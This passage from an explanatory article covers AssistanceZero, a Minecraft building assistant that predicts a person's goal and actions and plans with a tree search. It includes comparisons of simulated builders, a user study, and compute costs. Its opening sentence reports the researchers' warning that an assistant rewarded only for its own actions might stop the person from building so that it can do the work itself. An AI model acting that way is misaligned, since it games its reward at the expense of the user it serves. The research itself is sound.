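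Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may then gain from stopping the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a tree search. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules and the score. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks will earn points, so the network has to predict both. From the history of the game so far, it makes four predictions:

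- which action the assistant should take next
- how many points the pair will go on to earn
- which type of block belongs in each position
- what the person will do next

The search then tries out possible futures. At each imagined step it picks the assistant's action with the highest score:

score = estimated value + *c* × recommended probability × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this action)

The second part favours actions that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and *c* sets the weight of this part. The search then samples the person's action from the network's prediction, computes the new state of the grid, and estimates the points by averaging over the predicted house. When it reaches a situation it has not seen before, it uses the network's estimate of the points to come to update the estimates along the path. After these simulations, the assistant favours the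 action that the search has tried most.

This design avoids the two calculations that made earlier methods need so much computation. The network predicts the person's next action directly, so the assistant doesn't solve her planning problem. The network also doesn't list the possible houses, but gives a probability for each of ten block types in each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers instead of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. These are enough to score a single action, because each action changes only one block. They can't represent how positions depend on one another, for example that the roof will be either all wood or all stone. But the network predicts again after every move, so it can revise its prediction for the whole roof when she places the first piece of wood.

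Training works better than with PPO partly because the simulator has access to the real house and can correct the network's guesses directly. The network also needs a memory, because without one the assistant made no useful contribution to the house. A further adjustment stopped the network from fitting its predictions too closely to the houses it had seen most recently. Without it, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18% in a smaller test.

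### Eight models of a builder

Because the assistant learns from a simulated person, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the builder. Two, trained with PPO and AlphaZero, learned only to score points. The other six used recordings of five people building houses over 18 episodes. The people worked alone in half of the episodes, and in the rest an experienced player helped them without seeing the blueprint.

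Three of the six models imitated the recordings, using episodes with help, episodes without it, or both. The other three each combined one of these imitation models with a tree search, a method called piKL. The imitation model supplies actions a person might take, and the search shifts the choice towards those that get the house built.

The researchers scored each model by its cross entropy, which is lower when the model gives more probability to what people did. The table converts this score into the typical probability that the model assigned to each action of a person building alone.

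| Simulated builder | Typical probability given to a person's real action | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0005% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 0.1% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 15% | 41% |
| Imitation with search, all recordings | 14% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO builder, which approximates the usual Boltzmann-rational formula, trained for 32 million simulated steps and still predicted people's behaviour far worse than a model trained on 18 recordings. The pure imitation models predicted single actions best, but their small errors accumulated, so they built too slowly. Adding the search brought their speed close to that of people with almost no loss of accuracy. The weight the search gave to scoring points needed careful tuning, because one setting made the builder faster than people and another made it much slower.

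The researchers then trained one assistant with each of the eight builders and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the imitation-and-search builders generally did best, and those trained with the two reward-based builders did worst.

Even the best of these builders does little to represent teaching. Its search assumes that the assistant will do nothing, so it does not favour actions that would teach the assistant. The builder may still imitate some teaching if the recordings with a human helper contain any. Otherwise, AssistanceZero is close to a literal agent, and its success is evidence for realistic user models more than for teacher-aware ones. Part of its saving in computation comes from leaving out a level of nesting.

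### Results with simulated and real builders

For the final comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used the imitation-and-search builder trained on all the recordings. Alone, it took 245 building actions and completed 90% of the house on average. With AssistanceZero, it took 179 actions and completed 93%. The assistant built about a quarter of the house.

Two assistants trained by imitation barely helped, reducing the builder's work only to 240 and 241 actions. One learned from 10,000 simulated episodes to predict the builder's next action without seeing the goal, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. The other received further training on nine recorded episodes of the experienced human helper's actions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this second assistant because it had so few expert episodes to learn from, although the researchers tried 540 combinations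 of training settings to improve its performance.

Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the second imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. They did not know which assistant was which. Afterwards they rated each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average helpfulness |
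|---|---|
| Imitation training | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant would break other wrong ones itself. A literal agent can do this, because breaking a block is good evidence that it doesn't belong there, whether or not the person means to teach.

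The study did not include an assistant trained with full RLHF, so its results can't show whether an assistance game produces a better assistant than RLHF would. Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasonable grounds for leaving it out. Raters would have had to compare single actions, many of which are movements, and it is hard to say whether stepping left is more helpful than flying up. They also note that for language models, imitation training alone can come close to RLHF.

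### Is the saving worth the computing?

Training the assistant took 500 rounds, each with 64 steps in 256 copies of the game, or about 8.2 million steps. The assistant's search simulated 100 continuations of the game at each step, or about 820 million in total, not counting the simulated builder's own searches. Laidlaw and colleagues give these counts but no total in hours or money.

Running the trained assistant takes much less computation than training it. In tests it ran 20 simulations per move, about as many as a gaming graphics card from 2017 can run in real time. Even these may be unnecessary. When the researchers switched off the search and let the network choose directly, a simulated builder still needed 158 actions and the assistant still built 27% of the house. The instructions for the published code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, recommend this setting for computers without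 a graphics card. The search is therefore needed mainly to train the network, which any number of people can then use.

The system also required human effort up front. At 245 actions per house, the 18 recorded episodes contain roughly 4,400 building actions. If real users save 66 actions per house, as the simulated builder did, the savings would match that number after about 67 houses. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the researchers' work and assumes that real people save as much as the simulated builder. Still, for a product with thousands of users, recording the human data would take little effort compared with the effort saved.

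A new kind of task would require a new simulator, with realistic goals and a new model of the person. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having another language model play the user. The assistant's quality would then be limited by how well that model simulates the user. For a task that few people will ever do, asking the user a few more questions may well take fewer resources than this training.

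The nested models that need the least computation can be worthwhile on a much smaller scale. Peltola and colleagues' system looked only one step ahead and required no advance training on people, yet it gave its ten users better suggestions within 15 questions. But in Malik and colleagues' kitchen simulations, a literal robot did as well as a teacher-aware one when the teacher was perfect and the robot assumed she was rational, so solving the full game would have added computation without improving the result.

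Nobody has yet trained the Minecraft assistant with a simulated builder that expects it to learn. The builder would have to predict the assistant's response to each action it considered. Since the assistant plays about as well without its search, each prediction might take only one extra pass through the assistant's network. That would make the experiment practical, although the builder and the assistant would have to be retrained in turn as each adapted to the other.
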